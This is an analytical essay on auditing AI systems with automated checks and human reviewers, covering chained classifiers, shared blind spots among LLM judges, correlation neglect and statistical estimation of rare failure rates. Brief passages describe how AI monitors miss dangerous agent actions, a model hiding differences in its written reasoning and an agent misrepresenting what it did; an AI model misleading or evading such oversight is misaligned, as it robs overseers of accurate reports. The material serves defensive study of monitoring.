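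Claude Code's check has a fast first stage that gives a yes or no, and a slower second stage that reasons about the calls the first one flags. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone flags 8.5% of sound calls, and adding the second cuts this to 0.4%, so about one in 21 false flags remains. The share of real cases missed rises from 6.6% to 17%, although these percentages are rough because there were only 52 real cases. Both stages receive the same input and almost the same instructions, so they are likely to share errors. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the second stage on unfiltered calls, so readers cannot tell how much the two stages' errors overlap.

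In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Another stage that processed the same messages could easily make the same error.

So chaining is a good way to reduce the reading load, provided that somebody measures how well the second check performs on the cases the first one flags. Developers already rely on it when the first check flags far more than the example's 0.5%. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, and Kramár and colleagues passed 8% of cases from their probe to a language model. At 10%, the example's second check would receive a million interactions a month, too many for any team of people to read.

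### Hours taken from the random sample

The more serious objection is that, if the audit has a fixed budget, reviewing flags takes time away from reviewing the random sample, even if precision is much higher. Only the random sample gives auditors a dependable chance of seeing a kind of failure that nobody has thought to write a check for.

Suppose an update causes the system to invent medication doses in one interaction in 5,000, or 2,000 times a month. This failure would be four times as common as the password failure that the new check was built to detect, but no check covers it. The current random sample of 20,000 interactions would contain four such failures on average, and reviewers who recognise 80% of the failures they read would have a 96% chance of finding at least one in the first month. If the audit moved 15,000 of those readings to interactions flagged by the password check, the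 5,000 remaining random readings would give reviewers a 55% chance.

Axelsson's review contains some support for this. In an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, detectors that worked from descriptions of known attacks had sharply lower detection rates for kinds of attack that were new to them. A check that flags anything unusual might do better on new failures, but the detectors of that type in his review had false-alarm rates at least ten times what he required.

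The objection assumes that auditors would learn nothing about invented doses from the 15,000 flagged interactions. Nearly all of these are false alarms, and if they were otherwise typical of the traffic, they would contain invented doses at the usual rate, which attentive reviewers would notice. But false alarms about passwords come mostly from conversations about logins and accounts, where doses seldom come up. Reviewers checking whether a password leaked may also not be looking for anything else.

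How much the audit loses depends on how many random readings reviewers give up to read flags. If they read only 2,000 flags and keep 18,000 random readings, their chance of finding an invented dose in the first month falls from 96% to 94%, which seems a small loss for six more confirmed finds.

A simulation of another kind of audit also favours keeping both. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models the review of payments under SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It compares reviewing only the cases that an AI system flags with reviewing those cases and keeping ordinary review for the rest. When the system flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target with flags alone and 25 did with both flags and ordinary review, because ordinary review still found errors in unflagged cases. The simulation assumes that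 80% of flags are right, so it doesn't cover cases where over 99% are wrong.

Sceptics may doubt that a limit of 2,000 flags would last. If a patient's record leaks and it emerges that the check had flagged the conversation, the company will have to explain why nobody opened it, a question it wouldn't face if the random sample had simply missed the conversation. Managers would therefore feel pressure to read more flags each month and to take the hours from the random sample, where the loss doesn't show. Auditors who add the check would do well to fix the size of that sample before the first flags arrive.

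## The view that only a check with different blind spots adds anything

A count of finds and false alarms doesn't show which failures the reviewers would have caught without the check. Reliability engineers, who design systems such as aircraft controls, judge a second safeguard by what it catches that the first one misses. By that standard, a backup pump that stops in the same flood as the main pump adds nothing, even if it runs well in dry weather.

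Doctors reason in a similar way when they order a second test. Light parasitic infections are harder to detect than heavy ones, so two tests that both depend on the number of parasites will tend to miss the same patients, and a second negative result is less reassuring than it looks.

By this standard, an auditor should reject a highly sensitive check if the reviewers already recognise everything it flags, but welcome a weak one that flags only what they overlook.

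### How much the check could add if reviewers read everything

Suppose the reviewers in the constructed example could read all 10 million interactions. They would recognise 400 of the 500 failures, and the check would flag 200. The check's contribution depends on how many of its 200 are also among the reviewers' 400.

| | Caught by both | Reviewers only | Check only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
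| Greatest overlap | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent errors | 160 | 240 | 40 | 60 |
| Least overlap | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

The check would raise the share of failures caught by 8 percentage points if its errors were independent of the reviewers', and otherwise by anything from 0 to 20. If reviewers have sensitivity r and the check has sensitivity s, the share of failures that only the check catches is at least the larger of 0 and s − r, and at most the smaller of s and 1 − r. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't determine which of two checks adds more. Here, a check that catches 10% of failures might add 10 percentage points, more than one that catches 75% but only finds failures the reviewers already catch.

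In a treatment of diagnostic tests from 1985, Vacek expressed the dependence between two tests as a covariance, c. Among real failures,

share caught by both = rs + c

share caught by the check alone = s(1 − r) − c

With independent errors, c is zero. In the example, c can lie anywhere between −0.12 and +0.08, and at +0.08 the check adds nothing. That value corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, which sounds moderate but is the highest these two tests can have, because their sensitivities are so different.

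The covariance is positive if blatant failures are easier than subtle ones for both the reviewers and the check. Suppose half the failures are blatant and half are subtle. Reviewers recognise 95% of the blatant ones and 65% of the subtle ones, the check flags 70% and 10%, and errors are independent within each kind. The overall sensitivities are still 80% and 40%, but the check now catches 17.5 failures that reviewers miss, instead of 40.

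*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated hidden factors of this sort and found that statistical estimates that ignored the dependence were usually only slightly biased. This result is less reassuring for an auditor than for a researcher estimating how common a disease is, because a check adds only a little to good reviewers, and a modest covariance can remove more than half of that gain.

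### Measuring what is new

The table counts failures, but a check also changes how suspicious an auditor should be of each interaction. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) measure a signal's value by how much it could reduce a person's expected loss with the best possible use. The marginal value of a second signal is the value of having both minus the value of the first alone.

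Suppose the person states a probability of failure for each interaction and pays a logarithmic penalty for being wrong. The value of a signal is then its *mutual information* with the truth, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty, which statisticians count in bits. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds.) Write Y for whether the interaction contains a failure, H for the reviewer's verdict and A for the check's result. The marginal value of the check is

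I(Y; A, H) − I(Y; H) = I(Y; A | H)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, or what the check's result still reveals about the failure once the reviewer's verdict is known.

When failures are rare, the check provides about s log₂(s/f) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − f)) bits per failure, where s is the share of failures it flags and f is its false-alarm rate. With the example's figures, that is 2.09 bits per failure, or about 1,045 bits a month for the 500 failures. If reviewers read everything, only the 100 failures they miss remain to be discovered. With the same error rates, the check then adds about 209 bits if its errors are independent of the reviewers', less than one bit if it flags none of the 100, and about 764 bits, most of its standalone value, if it flags them all.

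Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. He describes an observer by the cases it cannot tell apart. A group of observers can tell two cases apart if at least one of them can. Adding a monitor therefore increases what the group can tell apart exactly when the new monitor separates some pair of cases that no existing monitor does.

Mahran gives the example of a judge that grades worked solutions only by their final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The judge cannot tell a valid solution from a flawed one that ends in the same digit. A longer rubric for final answers or a second copy of the judge wouldn't help, but an observer that reads only the reasoning would.

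This criterion works well for ruling monitors out, but it can't establish that one is worth having. For example, a check that flagged every interaction with an odd number of words would separate many pairs that reviewers treat alike. A monitor can also have access to a distinction without using it properly. In the Mythos 5 incident, access to the model's written reasoning didn't remove any distinction available to the monitor, yet the monitor flagged far fewer of the model's actions. Mahran grants that telling cases apart is necessary but not sufficient for judging them correctly. He also assumes that an observer either separates two cases or doesn't, and leaves open what happens when it separates them only some of the time, as real checks and reviewers do.

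### What low coverage does to the argument

The example so far has assumed that the reviewers read every interaction. At its actual coverage of 0.2%, they read one of the 500 failures on average. The check flags 40% of all failures, and excluding those the audit has already confirmed lowers that only to between 39.92% and 39.96%, depending on the overlap. The conditional mutual information is also nearly unchanged, at about 1,044 of the check's 1,045 bits, because nearly all interactions have no reviewer verdict for the check to repeat.

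Mahran's criterion gives the same result if the observer is the audit as it operates in practice. Such an audit cannot distinguish one unread interaction from another, so almost any check separates cases that the audit does not.

Overlap matters again when reviewers read the flagged interactions. If they read all 50,200, they recognise all 200 real failures when overlap is greatest, 160 when errors are independent and 100 when overlap is least, and they dismiss the rest as false alarms. If they had time to read only 20,000, they would confirm about 80, 64 or 40 real failures, respectively.

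At 0.2% coverage, the check that produces the most confirmed finds is the one that flags what the reviewers would flag themselves, whereas the best check when they read everything was the one that flagged what they overlook. Taken literally, then, the engineers' view is wrong for this audit, because a check with exactly the reviewers' blind spots would raise their confirmed finds from 0.8 to 80 a month with the same amount of reading.

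The engineers are still right about the failures that neither the reviewers nor the check can catch, which at the greatest overlap make up 100 of the month's 500. Reading more flags or taking a larger random sample won't reveal them. A team that sees its monthly finds rise a hundredfold may well stop looking for such failures.

The reversal also distorts how a team chooses between checks. Suppose two checks each flag 200 real failures and 50,000 sound interactions, but the first flags as many failures as possible that the reviewers can recognise, and the second as few as possible. After reading every flag, the team would confirm 200 failures from the first check and 100 from the second, and would put the second check's precision at 0.2% when it is really 0.4%. The team would probably drop the second check, although only that check flags failures the reviewers can't recognise. Training a classifier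 on the reviewers' past verdicts creates the same pressure, because the classifier learns to flag the kinds of failure they already recognise.

A check with different blind spots therefore adds little until the review process changes. Sending the same transcript to a second reviewer with the same training is unlikely to help much. Reviewers need information that distinguishes the cases they confuse. In OpenAI's Excel macro example, that information was the user's later message that all the data was gone. In the company's layered monitoring, it can be a network log that contradicts the agent's transcript.

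Logs have a further advantage when an AI agent might misrepresent what it did. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, can hide only differences that every source it doesn't control also fails to show. The proof assumes that the evaluator compares the sources and that the model's manipulation doesn't affect the others. By this argument, a record the agent can't edit adds more to an audit than another reader of the agent's own account.

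### Programs written separately that fail together

An auditor needs to know how much overlap to expect between the blind spots of different checks. Engineers faced this question when they tried to protect software in the way they protect hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware parts fail from physical wear, so a spare greatly improves reliability if the parts wear out independently. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and a second copy contains the same mistakes.

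The proposed remedy, *N-version programming*, was to have separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and let a majority vote decide. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the idea to 1978. Its appeal is that if three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

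Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the original conclusion, which rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

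Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the one problem they had set. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed their work. The result undermines the practice of multiplying two programs' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together. It doesn't show that extra versions are useless, because two programs can fail together more often than independence predicts and still do so much less often than either fails alone.

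Measuring the true rate of joint failure is hard when failures are rare. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the arguments for simply assuming it are too weak. The constructed audit has a milder form of this problem. To estimate overlap, auditors need known failures that both the reviewers and the check have examined, and the random sample supplies about one a month. (For the same reason, auditors should be wary of using the overlap between two checks to estimate how many failures both missed.)

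The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code notes that people have started to experiment with this. Model-written versions lack the separate teams that gave human-written versions whatever independence they had.

### Shared errors among language models

Many checks are now language models, and several studies have measured how often these models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different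 companies and with different designs.

A model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same wrong answer itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found, across 130 models, that mistakes grew more alike as capability rose. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar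 without also making it worse.

The same pattern holds among more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, the second will be right on 92% of the cases the first gets wrong. At a correlation of 0.56, it will be right on about 40% of them.

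Researchers often summarise such results as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made up of five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each. Their correlation was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar models could not have raised Kohli's panel above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, and the best single judge did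 about as well as the whole panel or better. However, some of those 51 items are ambiguous, and "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. These figures deserve less weight because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so the errors would be correlated even without a shared blind spot. The paper also notes signs that some of the answers had leaked into the training data.

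Mixing stronger and weaker models reduces shared errors more than mixing companies does. In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07, though their error rates differ so much that it couldn't have exceeded about 0.5. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models were much less accurate.

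That trade-off may be more favourable in an audit. When a weak judge with unusual blind spots is the only one that is right, the other judges usually outvote it. If any single flag can send an interaction to a reviewer, the reviewer can see the problems that only the weak judge caught, along with its false alarms.

These studies all measure overlap between models on test questions with known answers. The example depends on how much human reviewers and an automated check overlap on rare failures in live traffic, which none of the studies measures. They are more directly relevant to two other choices. An auditor who stacks one language model on another should expect the second to repeat many of the first one's errors, so the earlier calculations, which assume an independent second stage, are optimistic for that design. An auditor who builds a check from the same kind of model as the system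 under audit should expect it to accept some of that system's mistakes as correct.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap does further harm when people treat two dependent signals as separate evidence, a habit called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83% if the errors are independent. If the AI system instead repeats half of the doctor's false alarms, while its detections remain independent, the probability after two positive results is only about 9%. A doctor who believed the 83% figure and treated every patient with two positive results would treat roughly ten healthy people for every sick one.

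The same mistake is easy to make in an audit. A check flags a conversation because it mentions passwords repeatedly. The reviewer who opens it becomes uneasy for the same reason, treats the flag as confirmation, and records a leak, even though the repeated mentions are the only evidence and are weak.

Statistical tests can go wrong in this way too. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs, each with ten judges' votes, and tested whether one set of responses was better than the other. On one dataset, the result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

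Someone who combined the signals correctly could never lose by seeing the check's result, since the worst case would be to ignore it. Under correlation neglect that guarantee fails, and Amin and colleagues work out when. In their model a person estimates an uncertain quantity, the errors follow bell curves, and the loss is the squared error. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Let the weight of a piece of evidence be one divided by its variance, with w₀ for the person's prior belief and w for the person's own evidence. If λ is below one half, seeing the machine's signal always helps. If λ is above one half, it helps only when the machine's evidence has a weight greater than

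(w₀ + w)(2λ − 1)

Suppose the person already knows two-thirds of the machine's evidence, and the prior weighs as much as the person's own evidence. People would then decide better without the machine's evidence unless it weighs at least two-thirds as much as their own. These thresholds won't carry over to the example, because bell curves and squared error don't fit a rare yes-or-no failure. But the signals most likely to mislead are probably still weak ones that mostly repeat what the reviewer already knows.

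Ignoring the correlation between the two checks' misses also makes clean results look better than they are. Even if reviewers read everything, an auditor who multiplied the two miss rates and reported 60 missed failures a month could be overlooking another 40.

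## The view that a check should sharpen the estimated failure rate

For a survey statistician, the purpose of an audit is to estimate how often a system fails. A list of confirmed failures doesn't provide that rate, because the list also grows when reviewers search harder. Social media companies face the same problem when they report on content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) note in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a platform may remove more hate speech than it did last year because there is more hate speech, because it moderates more or because its policy changed. Facebook also publishes the prevalence of violations, which it estimates by labelling a sample of the content people saw.

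Human labels, meaning reviewers' verdicts on single interactions, are the expensive part of such an estimate, so statisticians value a check by the number of labels it saves. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but accuracy is a poor guide to how many labels a check saves. In the constructed example, a check that never flagged anything would be 99.995% accurate and would save no labels.

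Auditors have to measure the savings against random reading without the check. If reviewers read n random interactions, the standard error of their estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is about √(p/n) for a small failure rate p. With 20,000 readings in the example, the standard error is as large as the failure rate, so an estimate of 500 failures a month would typically be off by about 500. Cutting the standard error to half the true rate takes 80,000 readings, or four months' work.

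These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise 80%, the methods below all estimate the number of interactions that reviewers would call failures, which is 400 a month instead of 500. A check can't correct that error, because these methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth.

### Correcting the raw flag rate

The example's check flags 0.502% of interactions, about 100 times the failure rate of 0.005%. An auditor who knew the check's error rates could correct for this. As before, the share flagged is q = sp + f(1 − p), where s is sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for the failure rate gives

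p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges. It estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled.

With the example's exact figures, the formula returns the right answer, 0.005%. But it does so by subtracting 0.500% from 0.502%, so even a slight error in the false-alarm rate can swamp the result. In the notation used here, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is

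[ q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where N is the number of interactions the check has judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and failed interactions in the calibration set. Suppose N is so large that its term vanishes. To get a standard error of half the true rate, m₀ must then be about 51 million. The auditors would have to label the equivalent of five months' traffic in full to avoid reading 80,000 interactions. The sensitivity matters much less here, and a hundred known failures would make the uncertainty about it negligible.

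Even if both error rates were known exactly, an estimate based on one month's flags would still be unreliable. The number of false flags varies by chance by about 220 a month. Dividing that by s − f, which is 0.395, gives an error of roughly 560 failures, which is more than the 500 there are to count.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly, assuming that the judge can label unlimited cases at no cost. If the judge is equally accurate on sound and failed cases, it must be right more than 85% of the time to win at any failure rate. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time wins when the system fails in between 17% and 83% of cases, and one that is right 99% of the time wins when the failure rate is above about 1%. For rare failures, their condition reduces to approximately

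f < p × s(2s − 1)

A check with a sensitivity below 50%, like the one in the example, therefore can't be the better option, however few false alarms it raises. A check with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 28,000.

Current judges do poorly by this standard even where neither outcome is rare. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, and none improved on human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met the standard on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of preferences between answers, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

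Correction can also make a good judge's results worse. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put six models in the right order in 86% of trials on Chatbot Arena, but this fell to 46% after a correction that used 10% of the human labels for calibration. With 40% of the labels used for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. The raw figure was different because the test set was smaller. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never produced the right order, but correction with 10% of the labels raised its figure to 37%. The correction removes a systematic error but adds a random one, which is very large in the example.

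### Predicting the reviewers' verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes more modest use of a check. Reviewers go on reading their random sample, and the check serves to adjust the result. If the sample happens to contain more flags than the traffic as a whole, it probably also contains more failures than usual, so the auditor lowers the estimate slightly. In the version that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

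failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

The multiplier λ sets how much weight the flags receive. For any λ chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average whatever the check's error rates, but a poor choice can make the estimate much noisier.

The original method sets λ to 1, which treats each flag as a failure until a reviewer finds otherwise. In the example, a sample of 20,000 contains one failure and about 100 flags, give or take 10. Setting λ to 1 would let the chance variation in flags multiply the estimate's variance by 100, so 20,000 readings with the check would give an estimate no more precise than 200 readings without it.

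The best λ, when the check has judged far more traffic than people have read, is the difference between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged interactions. Here that is about 0.004, so ten surplus flags in the sample lower the estimated number of failures in it by 0.04. With this weight, Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives

variance = variance of random reading × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the check's flags and the reviewers' verdicts, and

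ρ² = p(s − q)² / ((1 − p) q(1 − q))

For the example, ρ² is 0.0016. The check saves 0.16% of the labels, or 31 readings out of 20,000, about an hour's work.

When failures are rare, ρ² is close to sensitivity times precision, so the check's low precision keeps the saving small. The stricter two-stage screening described earlier, which keeps 160 real flags and 1,000 false ones, would save 4.4% of the labels. Adding a third stage would leave 128 real flags and 20 false ones and raise the saving to 22%. Both percentages assume independent errors.

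Dorner, Nastl and Hardt state a limit on such savings in the title of their 2025 paper, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as judge won't beat twice the data*, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites. For rare failures, the approximation above gives a limit of the same size if the check makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures. The check's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false flags, so under this condition it raises at least as many false flags as correct ones. Its precision is then at most one half, and so is the saving, which means the check helps at most as much as doubling the human labels. The check in the example meets the condition, since it makes about 50,300 mistakes a month on a system that fails 500 times.

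### Letting the check decide where reviewers read

A weak check helps much more if it changes which interactions people read. The auditor divides the traffic into flagged and unflagged interactions and has reviewers read random selections from both, at different rates. The estimated number of failures is

(number flagged × share of failures among the flagged readings) + (number unflagged × share of failures among the unflagged readings)

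Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. An inexpensive measurement covers many cases, here all the traffic, and an expensive one covers a sample chosen using the first one's results. The estimate is right on average even if the check is poor, because only reviewers decide what counts as a failure and the weights correct for the uneven selection.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, tells the auditor how to divide the readings. Each group gets a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the verdicts in it, which for rare failures is about the square root of the group's failure rate. In the example, reviewers would read about 1,100 flagged interactions and 18,900 unflagged ones. Flagged interactions make up only 0.5% of the traffic but get 5.5% of the reading, because failures are more common there. Dividing the resulting variance by that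 of a random sample of the same size gives, for rare failures,

(√((1 − s)(1 − q)) + √(sq))²

If the check flags interactions at random, s equals q and the ratio is 1, which is the same break-even point as for the number of finds. With the example's figures, the ratio is 0.67, so the check saves a third of the readings. At 90% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, the ratio would be 0.15.

The table shows how many labels each method needs to bring the standard error down to half the true rate, assuming the check has judged an unlimited amount of traffic.

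| Method | Labels at 40% sensitivity | Labels at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the flag rate | 51 million | 10 million |
| Prediction with λ = 1 | 8 million | 8 million |
| Random reading, no check | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Prediction with the best λ | 79,900 | 79,400 |
| Reading flagged and unflagged interactions at different rates | 53,500 | 11,700 |

Misses limit how much the check can save when it guides the reading. Even if it never raised a false alarm, the ratio at 40% sensitivity would be 0.60, hardly better than 0.67. The 300 failures it misses are scattered among 9.9 million unflagged interactions, where reviewers can find them only by chance. Each failure they find there represents about 526 interactions, compared with about 46 for each one they find among the flags. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged interactions.

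This reverses the sceptics' advice on thresholds. They would make the check stricter to raise its precision, but an auditor who wants a better estimate should do the opposite, since reviewers needn't read every flag. The same textbook model of scores as before gives these results:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Flags a month | Variance relative to random reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 17% | about 5,000 | 0.85 |
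| 1 in 200 | 40% | about 50,000 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 20 | 75% | about 500,000 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | about 1 million | 0.43 |

In the last row, the check produces a million flags a month. A security officer would consider that far too many, but reviewers would read fewer than 9,000 of them.

The statistician's allocation is close to the compromise suggested earlier, in which reviewers read 2,000 flags and a random sample of 18,000. The compromise reduces the standard error to 83% of what random reading alone would give, compared with 82% for the best allocation. Auditors who want to find more failures and also improve the estimate therefore lose very little precision by choosing the compromise.

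Neyman's rule uses failure rates that the auditor doesn't know beforehand, but a moderately wrong guess does little harm. If the auditor believed the check's sensitivity was 90% when it was 40%, they would read about 3,500 flags, and the variance ratio would be 0.74 instead of 0.67.

A more serious danger is overconfidence when reviewers happen to find no failures among the unflagged readings. Those 18,900 readings contain 0.57 failures on average, so this happens in 57% of months. The estimate is then based on the flags alone and comes to about 200 failures, with an apparent 95% interval of roughly 10 to 390, which excludes the true number, 500. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 18,900 readings is still consistent with up to about 1,600 failures among the unflagged interactions, and the auditors should report that figure too.

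*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) refines the method for checks that give scores instead of yes-or-no flags. Ideally, an auditor would read only the defective cases, but that would require knowing the labels in advance. The paper's practical method divides cases into groups and samples the more suspicious ones within each group more often. The grouping protects the estimate when the scores are badly calibrated.

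Savings are smaller when people review a meaningful share of every part of the material and failures aren't rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers human ratings that a language model predicts well for some material and badly for the rest. Sending more of the human reviews to the badly predicted material reduced the number needed by at most 12.9%, in a case where the model explained 80% of the variation in ratings for the well-predicted material and 10% for the rest.

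### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest has used a scheme of this kind every day for over a year, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given rule, so items with more views count for more.

Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score. The chance of drawing an item into the sample is proportional to

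views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk influence the draw, and Pinterest uses 1 for both. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every item eligible, even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the scores affect which items it samples but not which ones it counts as violations.

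Over a year of production, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest doesn't disclose how common the violations are, but they must be far more common than the example's failures, because in one area 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect weekly changes of 5%. At one violation in 20,000, a day's labels would contain about five violations even after an elevenfold increase.

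A simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows that the sample with the most violations may not give the best estimate. With violations in 0.5% of items, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4 the share rose to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because the sampling favored high-scoring items so heavily that a handful of low-scoring items, each with a huge weight, determined the estimate.

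When the researchers degraded the risk scores to imitate an outdated model, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence intervals widened by 27% under moderate degradation and 63% under severe degradation. Correcting a raw flag rate is less robust, because a change in the check's behaviour can shift the estimate itself.

But Pinterest's estimates don't depend on human labels for every sampled item. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. This brings false alarms back in. If the labelling model has sensitivity r and false-alarm rate f, the relative error in the measured failure rate is approximately

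f/p − (1 − r + f)

Misses can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false alarms can raise it by any percentage if p is small enough. With a violation rate of 0.1%, a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% would give an estimate 90% too high. At the example's failure rate, the estimate would be about 21 times the true rate. Reweighting can't fix this because it corrects only for the uneven sampling.

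Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the labelling model to minimise false alarms while meeting a sensitivity requirement. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the example, a tenth of the failure rate is 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, the auditors would need 600,000 labelled sound interactions without a false alarm to show that a model's false-alarm rate was below that. Pinterest's savings, which include a labelling cost about 95% lower than that of human review, are therefore hard to achieve for failures this rare. An audit can use the same sampling method, but people will have to do the labelling or at least confirm each failure the model reports.

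Pinterest does some of this confirming when measured violations rise suddenly. It has the model label the sampled items again and sends the most influential ones to experts. Dobi and colleagues also report that in many policy areas, ambiguous rules and shifts in the mix of content cause more of the day-to-day changes than sampling error does. More labels wouldn't reduce the changes from those two sources.

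### Whether the error rates carry over

The 2026 methods for correcting noisy judges differ most in their requirements for the human-labelled set. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays right on average even when the failure rate differs between the labelled set and the cases under evaluation, provided that the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both. In their simulation, the true share of correct answers was 50% in the cases under evaluation and between 25% and 75% in the labelled set. The correction stayed accurate, while the alternatives, including prediction-powered inference, were biased whenever the two shares differed.

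Chen and colleagues reach a different recommendation because they assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. They prove that, under this assumption, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, even with λ fixed at 1. In the example, prediction-powered inference needs 8 million labels and the Rogan–Gladen correction needs 51 million. An auditor who labels a fresh random sample every month can rely on Chen and colleagues' assumption, but one with an old calibration set needs Lee and colleagues'.

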